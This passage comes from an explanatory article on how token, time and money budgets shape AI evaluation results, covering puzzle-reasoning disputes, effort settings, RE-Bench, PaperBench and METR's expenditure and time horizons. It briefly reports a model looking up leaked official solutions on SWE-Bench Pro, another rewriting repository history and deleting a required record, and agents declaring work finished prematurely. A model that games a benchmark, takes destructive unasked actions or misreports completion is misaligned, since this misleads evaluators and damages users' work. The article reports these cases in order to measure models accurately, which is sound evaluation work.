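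Some of the recorded failures reflect the scoring rule more than the budget or the model. MirrorCode counts a task as solved only if the new program passes every test. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but they count as unsolved because they failed on one unusual case in a command for editing dates.

MirrorCode also offers a reasonable compromise on feedback. Agents can check their work against visible tests as often as they like, much as a programmer would, but on average 34% of the tests stay hidden until the end, so an agent can't pass those by storing answers it has seen. The original programs are public, and the models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of being memorised and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most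 of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it contributed.

### One famous problem at several budgets

The unit-distance problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points lie on a flat surface. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of test-time compute and published the success rates.

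According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, the chart indicates that the internal model solved the problem in only about half its attempts, even with the largest token budget. A single attempt at that budget was therefore about as likely to fail as to succeed, even though the model was able to solve the problem. Five independent attempts would have given the model about a 97% chance of solving it at least once.

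Using the same curve, *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) finds that lengthening the model's reasoning raised its success rate faster than spending the same compute on several shorter parallel attempts would have. This agrees with the FrontierMath results for the newest models. Rybin also estimates that the successful reasoning took at most one to two million tokens and cost no more than $100. The estimate relies on a guess that the full reasoning was about 20 times as long as the 120-page summary OpenAI released. If half the attempts fail, a proof would cost twice as much on average, plus the time mathematicians spend checking each candidate.

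OpenAI measured this curve because the model had already solved the problem. The curve is good evidence that a small budget can cause failure, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The company had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the curves for those it didn't solve might have stayed at zero at every budget.

A human mathematician's experience with the problem resembles an agent's run under a cap. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly considered disproving the conjecture in a similar way but gave up because this kind of approach takes a lot of time and often fails. He had good reasons to spend his time on something else, so we can infer little about whether he could have found the proof.

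GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, also disproved the conjecture after the mathematician Xiao Ma gave it a small hint. Unlike extra tokens or the message that an answer is wrong, a hint supplies part of the solution. GPT-5.5's success shows that it could complete the argument from that starting point. Testing whether it could also have reached the starting point by itself would require running it without the hint at several budgets, as OpenAI did with its internal model.

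## Cases where more budget does not help, or where its role is disputed

When a model fails with most of its budget unspent, it's unclear whether the limit played any part. The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

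Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi. The models had no tools and had to write out every move. A simulator checked the moves, and one wrong move meant failure. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell gradually and then dropped to almost zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight discs. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to reason.

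### Did the models have room to write the answer?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures came from limits on answer length. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens to write.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to write the moves once | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
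| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 13 or more discs, the full list of moves doesn't fit within the token limit, so no model could have succeeded. Twelve discs is borderline. The list fits once, but the instructions told models to include a complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. Writing it once there and again in the answer would take about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. At eight discs, where most models' accuracy had already collapsed, more than twenty copies would fit. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the sizes above 12 discs.

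Lawsen also argues that models stopped early because they expected the answer to be too long. In one replication, a model ended its list "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would explain only missing moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found incorrect ones, usually early in the list. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023.

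When Lawsen asked models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Writing out the moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. The models evidently knew the method, and Shojaee and colleagues found that putting it in the prompt didn't help, which suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying it out. They excluded tools to test the model's own reasoning. A model that can run code counts as a different system, and *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that it can do much better. On another task, accuracy without tools fell towards chance as the number of steps grew, but it stayed high for reasoning models that could run code.

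### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes 255 moves without a mistake only 8% of the time. At 99.9% per move, the figure is 77%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this kind of calculation to argue that the puzzle failures were mistakes in execution. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and nothing corrects a mistake, the longest task that a model completes with probability *s* has about

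*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. For *s* = 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving models a list of words with a number attached to each, then naming words one at a time and asking for the running total. Without reasoning tokens, even the best model in their main test fell below 50% within 15 turns, and its accuracy per turn got worse as it went on. Models made more mistakes after the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history. Reasoning models didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

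If execution errors cause the failures, more room to write shouldn't help much, but a way to catch errors should. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, also split up the task but added a vote on every move, sampling the next move repeatedly until one candidate was *k* votes ahead of every other. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

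If the correct move competes with one wrong alternative, it wins the vote with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

For a model that gets each move right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing all million moves. Requiring a lead of four would raise that to about 99%, but would take more than four million calls to the model. With the same accuracy, a single long answer would have almost no chance of getting past a thousand moves.

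Voting works only if the correct move is the most likely one. At *p* = 40%, a three-vote lead picks the correct move 23% of the time and a ten-vote lead less than 2% of the time, so spending more makes the result worse. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in the checkers puzzle. Most moves were easy, but models were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, which differed between models. With 12 checkers of each colour, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 16% of runs with voting, and in 56% when the researchers also had it predict several moves ahead wherever the votes disagreed. A model can therefore fail with any number of votes and still succeed when the evaluator spends the tokens differently.

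### Impossible puzzles and unspent tokens

Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that with a boat for three, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, so a score of zero on it is not evidence about the model's ability or its budget.

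Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases but noted that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. No token limit can explain those failures, but they don't show a limit common to all reasoning models either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles of that size in tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues. With a boat that holds four, it could move 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

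In Apple's tests, the models at first wrote more reasoning tokens as the puzzles got harder. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, they began to write fewer, although most were far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. A higher limit wouldn't have helped these runs, since the existing one hadn't stopped them. But a model that stops early may not have performed as well as it can, so unused tokens don't prove inability.

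Repeated attempts could also have changed some results. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, so 25 independent attempts would almost certainly include at least one success.

The token limit can therefore explain the failures at 13 discs or more, and perhaps some at 12. The failures at eight to ten discs are evidence that these models couldn't reliably carry out hundreds of moves in one answer without tools, but not that they didn't understand the puzzle or that a system built from similar models couldn't solve it.

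### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find out when this happens. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. It kept returning to the irrelevant numbers in its written reasoning.

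In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely fixed the problem, so the harm depended on the information it had as well as how long it reasoned.

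Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the model to use more or fewer tokens. In the natural version, they collected five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. The natural version is weaker evidence that length causes mistakes, because a model that has gone wrong may write more while trying to recover. This could explain why the two versions gave different results on a set of logic puzzles, where longer natural answers were less accurate for nearly all models but asking for more reasoning often helped. The largest puzzles needed only about 6,400 tokens to solve directly, and the models could use 16,000 for reasoning, so the token limit doesn't explain the failures.

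The researchers designed these tasks to expose the problem, and they found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests. The results therefore show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often. They also show why an agent can't always do with a larger budget what it can do with a smaller one, since the larger budget may change how it works. A request to think for longer changes what the model writes from the start, whereas an undisclosed cap only determines when the software stops it.

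### Effort settings

Many developers now let users set how much a model reasons, for example to low, medium or high. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) compared these settings for eight models on four benchmarks. The table shows the share of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench that four of the models each solved.

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
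| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39% | 49% | 53% | 63% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 66% | 76% | 76% | 85% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | not available | 78% | not tested | 81% | 73% |
| Inkling | 43% | 31% | 29% | 36% | 37% |

Higher effort usually raised scores, but not always. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high effort to the next setting up, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models failed at least one task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

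Much of this could be chance, because each model tried each Terminal-Bench task only once per setting. If GPT-5.6-sol had a 50% chance of solving each of 26 tasks at both settings, we would expect it to gain six or seven tasks and lose as many, even if effort made no difference. Sun and colleagues therefore also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark with four runs per task at each setting. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between its high setting and the next one up, but they report that such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The evidence doesn't show that higher effort made models unable to do particular tasks.

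Fixed limits may have caused some of the losses. The time limit on each Terminal-Bench task stayed the same at every effort setting, so a model that reasoned for longer had less time left to act. On SWE-Bench Pro, a working solution counted as a failure if the run cost more than $5. An evaluator who raises the effort setting without raising the other limits may in practice tighten the budget.

Extra work can also do damage in individual runs. In one task, an agent had to remove secrets from a code repository. GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting. At its highest setting, it did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep.

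Higher effort can also raise a score for the wrong reason. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment sometimes contained the official solution in the project's history. Between low effort and the highest setting tested, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6-sol looked up the solution rose from 16% to 75%, and its score rose from 61% to 77%. In a corrected environment that removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59% at both settings. The sample had only 44 tasks, but the extra effort seems to have helped mainly by giving the model more chances to look up the solution.

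Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest if a checker rejects the result. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% compared with always using the highest setting, and cost 17% less. However, the mixed policy allowed two attempts, while the highest-effort policy allowed only one. On DeepSWE, where the researchers could compare pairs of attempts, low effort followed by high effort succeeded on 76.8% of tasks, and two attempts at the higher setting succeeded on 79.9%. Mixing the settings saves money, but repeated attempts at high effort are a better way to measure the most a model can do, at least on DeepSWE.

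A score that stays the same at every effort setting may only mean that the test is too easy. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes two tasks on which Claude Opus 5 scored the same at all five effort levels. It got full marks on one. On the other it seemed to miss 2 of 31 operations, but both apparent misses were errors in the checker. HealthBench scores also levelled off at a small budget. When scores level off, an evaluator has to check whether the scoring left any room to improve.

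### Plateaus that training can move

If a model stops improving beyond 100,000 tokens even though the tasks are solvable and the scoring is sound, it may never have learned to use more. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes two kinds of models. Some gain from extra compute only up to the amount they used per task in training, while others keep gaining beyond it, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. A model that lacks this ability and was trained on reasoning of up to 100,000 tokens gets no further benefit from a budget of a million. Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had this limit, and that developers began to overcome it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

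The definition needs a reference point for the amount of compute used in training. The maximum would be a poor choice, because a single unusually long task could raise it a lot while teaching the model little. Tillman instead chooses a level *N* such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than *N* each. He then proposes two measures:

- The **ceiling** is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. If a model improves up to 20 times *N* and no further, its ceiling is 20.
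- The **slope** compares the gains beyond *N* with those that the earlier part of the curve would predict. If *f* is a curve fitted to the results below *N*, the slope at a larger amount of compute *C* is the number *p* for which *f*(*N*) + *p*[*f*(*C*) − *f*(*N*)] equals the measured performance.

For example, suppose a model's score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens and reaches 40% at *N* = 100,000. If that trend continued, the model would score 50% at a million tokens. The slope falls to 0.6 times its earlier value if the model scores 46% instead, and to 0.1 times if it scores 41%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a rise from 40% to 41% is a gain of one task, which an evaluator could easily mistake for no gain.

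Outside evaluators can see where a curve flattens, but they usually can't calculate either measure, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used per task in training. So they can't tell whether a model levelled off at its training length or far beyond it.

The distinction makes concrete the earlier objection that using a long time well is itself a skill. It fits AISI's finding that older models gained less from very large budgets on hacking tasks, although AISI's results don't show that longer training tasks were the cause. If a model's performance levels off well below its token cap, its remaining failures are fairly good evidence that it can't do those tasks with more tokens in the same scaffold. They are much weaker evidence about the next version, because training on longer tasks may let it keep improving past that point and solve some of the same tasks with tokens that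 didn't help before.

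## Trials that compare AI agents with human experts over different amounts of time

When an agent's score levels off, comparing it with the scores of human experts given the same time can show whether a higher score was possible. METR made this comparison in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning research tasks.

### RE-Bench: agents ahead at two hours, experts ahead at 32

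METR's Neev Parikh described the method in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. One task is to speed up a small program that runs on a GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models. Another is to build a language model without using division or exponentiation, which rules out most textbook designs. A third is to repair a model that METR has partly scrambled.

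Each task starts from a working solution that scores 0. A score of 1 matches the solution of the person who designed the task, who typically spent between a few days and a week on it. Scores in between are roughly proportional. If the starting program takes 100 seconds and the designer's takes 50, a program that takes 75 seconds scores about 0.5. Experts and agents could check their score whenever they liked.

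METR found its experts among professional contacts, PhD students and its own job applicants, and gave each a task that suited their background. Most did one task, for up to eight hours. They had the same computing resources as the agents and could use the internet and chatbots.

With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, according to *Technical Performance*, a review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). With eight hours, the agents ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts, so most experts were ahead. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

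Parikh's explanation is that experts spent much of the first two hours reading and getting familiar with the task, and had few results to show until later. Agents wrote and tested code within minutes and often made some progress in the first quarter of an hour. After that, they tended to get stuck trying variations of their first approach.

### How METR built the 32-hour figures

No expert or agent worked on a task for 32 hours straight. METR divided each agent's total time into separate runs, each starting from scratch, and kept the best score. An eight-hour budget could be split into sixteen 30-minute runs or four two-hour runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with 30-minute runs and OpenAI's o1-preview with two-hour runs. Parikh says that all the models did much better with sixteen short runs than with a single eight-hour run. An evaluator who gave each agent only one long run would therefore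 have underestimated it.

METR treated 32 hours of expert time as four different people working eight hours each. It repeatedly drew groups of people who had attempted the same task, took the best score in each group and averaged the results. Suppose six people attempt a task and score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Their average after eight hours is 0.5. If we repeatedly draw four of the six at random and keep the best score each time, the average is 0.92. The human score at "32 hours" is then almost twice the score at eight hours, although nobody worked for more than eight hours.

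The experts' lead at 32 hours therefore shows only that the best of four people beat the best of many short agent runs, not what one person would have done with four working days. She could have built on what she learned on the first day, which METR's method doesn't account for, but she might also have lacked a skill that one of the other three had.

METR's method requires a way to tell which attempt was best and a task that can be restarted from scratch. Parikh points out that many real tasks can't be restarted this way, because mistakes are hard to undo. He also expected better scaffolds to raise the agents' scores, since METR had spent little time on elicitation.

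### PaperBench: people who did work for 48 hours

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison at OpenAI in which people worked on one task for much longer. The task was to replicate a recent AI research paper by writing all the code from scratch and running the experiments. The benchmark covers 20 papers and divides them into 8,316 requirements, so an attempt can earn partial credit.

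Eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three attempts at each. After a week, the researchers let only the best attempt on each paper continue. On the three papers where that attempt reached 48 hours of work, the average score at that point was 41.4%. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. As in RE-Bench, the agent led at first, but its score rose little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because it uses the best of their three attempts but o1's average over three runs.

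How the agents used their time affected the result as much as how much time they had. In the main experiment, which had a 12-hour limit, all the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, saying that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop and changed the prompts to encourage work in small steps. o1's average score across the 20 papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Extending the limit to 36 hours raised it only to 26.0%.

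The first gain shows that o1 could do more of the work than it did within the original limit. The second suggests that a longer limit wouldn't have helped much more with that scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 21.0% to 16.1% after the same changes, so the new prompts probably affected the scores as well as the extra working time.

Some recent agents still stop early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agents could check their remaining time and money at any time. Both projects used less than half of their money for model calls, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Competitors with the same allowance may therefore use very different amounts of it, so researchers have to report what each one used.

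Agents have improved a great deal on both RE-Bench and PaperBench. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (February 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 matched a 24th-percentile expert on RE-Bench when both had eight hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's later records, lists pass rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6. On one of the PaperBench papers, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports scores between 45% and 61% for a range of agent systems. These results don't track experts' progress alongside agents', so they can't show whether experts would still overtake agents given more time. They do show that scores from 2024 and early 2025 are a poor guide to how current models perform.

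### What "equal time" can mean

METR gave experts and agents equal clock time on RE-Bench because that was the simplest thing to hold constant. Equal money would have been harder to arrange, Parikh says, because the experimenters would have wanted to vary spending on labour and on computing separately. There are at least four reasonable ways to make a contest equal:

- **Clock time** runs while people sleep and while agents work through the night.
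- **Labour hours** count only the time that someone spends working. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is the time it is running.
- **Money** covers wages or tokens, and ideally the cost of experiments too.
- **Experimental compute** covers the GPU time that experiments use, but not the computation that goes into an agent's own reasoning.

Even labour hours need a definition. Participants in PaperBench worked part-time over up to four weeks and recorded their hours, but PaperBench also counted time when their machines were running experiments unattended. A ten-hour experiment left running overnight therefore used up ten of a participant's 48 hours.

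Suppose an expert and an agent each try to make a program 5% faster. The expert takes one working week, at $120 an hour, and runs a few carefully chosen experiments. The agent works for 60 hours without a break, uses $15 of tokens an hour, and runs ten times as many experiments. GPU time costs $2.50 an hour.

| What it takes to gain 5% | Expert | Agent | Who does better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
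| Clock time from Monday at 9 a.m. | 104 hours (Friday, 5 p.m.) | 60 hours (Wednesday, 9 p.m.) | Agent |
| Hours of work | 40 | 60 | Expert |
| Total cost | $4,850 | $1,400 | Agent |
| GPU time for experiments | 20 hours | 200 hours | Expert |

A manager who needs the result by Thursday would choose the agent, and one with a single GPU to share among many projects would choose the expert. The ranking by cost also depends on how much GPU time the experiments need. If every experiment needed 32 times as much, the expert's total would be $6,400 and the agent's $16,900. Parikh argues more generally that trying many times is much less of an advantage when each attempt uses up something expensive.

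Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, get 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. Google DeepMind's 2024 system scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, but it took days on some of the problems, so its score doesn't show how it would have done under contest rules. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the 4.5 hours, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

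The mathematician Terence Tao has said that the format of a mathematics contest changes the result. A student who had days for each problem might win a better medal. Giving models and students the same time limit doesn't make the amounts of work equal, because a company can run many copies of a model at once while each contestant works alone.

### The budget at which people become better value

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to compare agents and people by cost over a whole range of budgets. Let *A*(*x*) be the agent's score after spending *x* dollars and *H*(*x*) the score that people reach for the same money. The agent's expenditure horizon is the largest budget *x* for which

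*A*(*x*) ≥ *H*(*x*).

If the agent scores higher at first and people later overtake it, as in RE-Bench and PaperBench, the horizon is the amount of time at which their scores are equal.

Suppose people improve a program by 1% for every $2,500. An agent finds improvements worth 1.2% with its first $500 and then nothing more. People need $3,000 to reach 1.2%, so the agent's horizon is $3,000. A second run of the same agent wouldn't double the gain if it only found the same improvements again. METR compares this to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches, and who quickly picks those apples but gets no more by staying longer.

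In this example, a sensible buyer would switch to people after spending $500 on the agent, not at the horizon, because the agent achieves nothing more after that. By then it has done work that would have cost $3,000 in human labour, a saving of $2,500. METR describes this saving as a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value, but prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

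Earlier time-horizon studies also use human working times, but they use them to measure the difficulty of tasks that agents either pass or fail. The expenditure horizon uses continuous scores and measures the agent's spending and the human's on the same scale.

### The NanoGPT trial

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project whose contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

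To estimate how much human labour progress takes, METR interviewed two of the most productive contributors about six of their improvements. The six took about 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model use the code and discussions to estimate the hours behind other contributions. It raised the model's estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

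The true figure could be quite different. The estimate leaves out about 500 more hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. It also leaves out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the improvements. Counting that effort would increase the human time behind the same progress and lengthen the agents' horizons.

METR then ran six models, each starting from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. A run could cost up to $10,000 and last up to five days, with 32 GPUs available throughout. The software encouraged agents to keep working, because they often said they were finished without trying very hard.

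Training times vary a little by chance, so an agent that tests hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will tend to keep some that were just lucky. METR therefore re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. All the models had seemed to make progress at first, but the gains of the two older ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared in the re-runs, which left them with horizons of zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which METR equates to one or two typical human contributions.

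The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 in the last row is more than METR spent on any run, so the figure is presumably based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more after the first $10,000. The two models switch order under the lowest estimate of human cost, though the difference between them is small.

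METR thinks its scaffold was inefficient. Because so many GPUs were always available, the agents ran many experiments, which made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. With a better scaffold, the agents would probably reach the same improvements for less money, but METR doubts that they would find larger ones or that the horizons would change much. Cheaper progress might not matter because, if the hypothetical agent above needed only $250 to reach 1.2%, people would still catch up at $3,000.

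Some of the confirmed gains were also of little use to anyone else. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected several others because they were tuned too closely to the exact finishing line.

As on MirrorCode, the large budget makes the failures of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 better evidence of inability, though they come from one run per model in one scaffold. The starting code was also hard to improve, because contributors had worked on it for almost two years and already added some improvements that came from AI. METR first used a much older version, but dropped those runs after Claude Opus 4.7 proposed "known speedrun improvements" that evidently came from its training data.

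### When the curves never cross

The expenditure horizon has no finite value if an agent does better than people at every budget, because their performance curves never cross. A very long horizon would be unreliable, because when the two curves rise at nearly the same rate, a small error in either one can move their crossing point a long way.

In a separate review of such measures, METR notes that the relative cost of reaching a fixed score can still be used in this situation. If people need $9,000 to reach a certain score and an agent needs $300, the agent costs one-thirtieth as much at that score, whether or not the curves cross. The comparison requires a score that both can reach.

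*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a similar ratio but measures GPU time instead of money. Its eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, test how well a researcher chooses experiments and interprets the results. The model or human expert describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Differences in programming skill therefore have little effect on the comparison. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours of elapsed time, and models can't stop until one of the two runs out.

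Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each. If the experts' best attempt uses all 40 GPU hours to reach its final score and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model is twice as efficient. If the model's final score is lower, the comparison uses the GPU hours each took to reach that lower score. The experts' best score can't show how far ahead a model is once the model has passed it, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result.

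Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which corresponds to doing in about 17 GPU hours what took the experts 40. Its advantage in the final result was much smaller. Its improvement over a weak starting solution was 1.14 times the experts'. Its runs cost $282 on average, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against cost, Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts for less money throughout, so it had no well-defined expenditure horizon.

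Results for an older model in the same trial, Opus 4.8, show that the choice of unit matters in practice. Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient with GPU time as the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But each run cost about $190 in fees for all the AI models involved and at most $100 in GPU time, so for the price of one expert's attempt, a company could have paid for about 30 runs and kept the best.

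Equal GPU time also doesn't limit how much a model can reason between experiments. Opus 5.0 was 0.58 times as efficient as the experts at its low effort setting, 0.97 times at medium and 1.29 times at maximum. It was clearly worse than the experts at the low setting, but the differences at the other two were too small to tell which was better. An evaluator who tested only the low setting would have concluded that people were better at choosing experiments, when the model had only reasoned less than it could have.

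Some conditions favoured the experts, who were paid to read about their field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Their best attempt at each task counted, whereas a model's result was an average over six runs. Others favoured the models. Unlike the participants in RE-Bench and PaperBench, the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The tasks also had quick, precise scoring, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. With so few tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, but it suggests that the models' lead may not carry over to messier problems.

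The newer models also used the later part of their budget better. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every attempt had ended sooner, Opus 5.5 was still 2.0 to 2.4 times as efficient as the experts at every budget from 10 to 40 GPU hours. A longer budget made almost no difference to this lead, whereas in RE-Bench it had put the agents behind the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models with more GPU time.

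## How the budget changes time-horizon estimates

TasteVal and RE-Bench compare agents with experts on seven or eight tasks. METR uses a broader measure, the time horizon, to follow many models over several years. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Every run used to estimate a time horizon has a budget. When AISI raised that budget for its hacking tasks, the estimated horizons became several times as long.

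### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

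METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successes in one hour and in four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.

Each agent then attempts every task about eight times in the original study and six in the current procedure, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

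The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and β are the values that best fit the results. The predicted chance of success is 50% on a task of length *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The predicted chance is 80% at a length of *h*/4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

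One limitation of the method is that doing better on very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because one curve with two parameters has to fit all the results (METR, 2026). The extra successes flatten the curve, which moves the point where it crosses 80% towards shorter tasks. The fit also includes a small penalty on steep curves. A mistake in this penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and generally lowered 80% horizons until METR (2026) corrected it in March. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are still wrong by an order of magnitude.

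### What a two-hour horizon means

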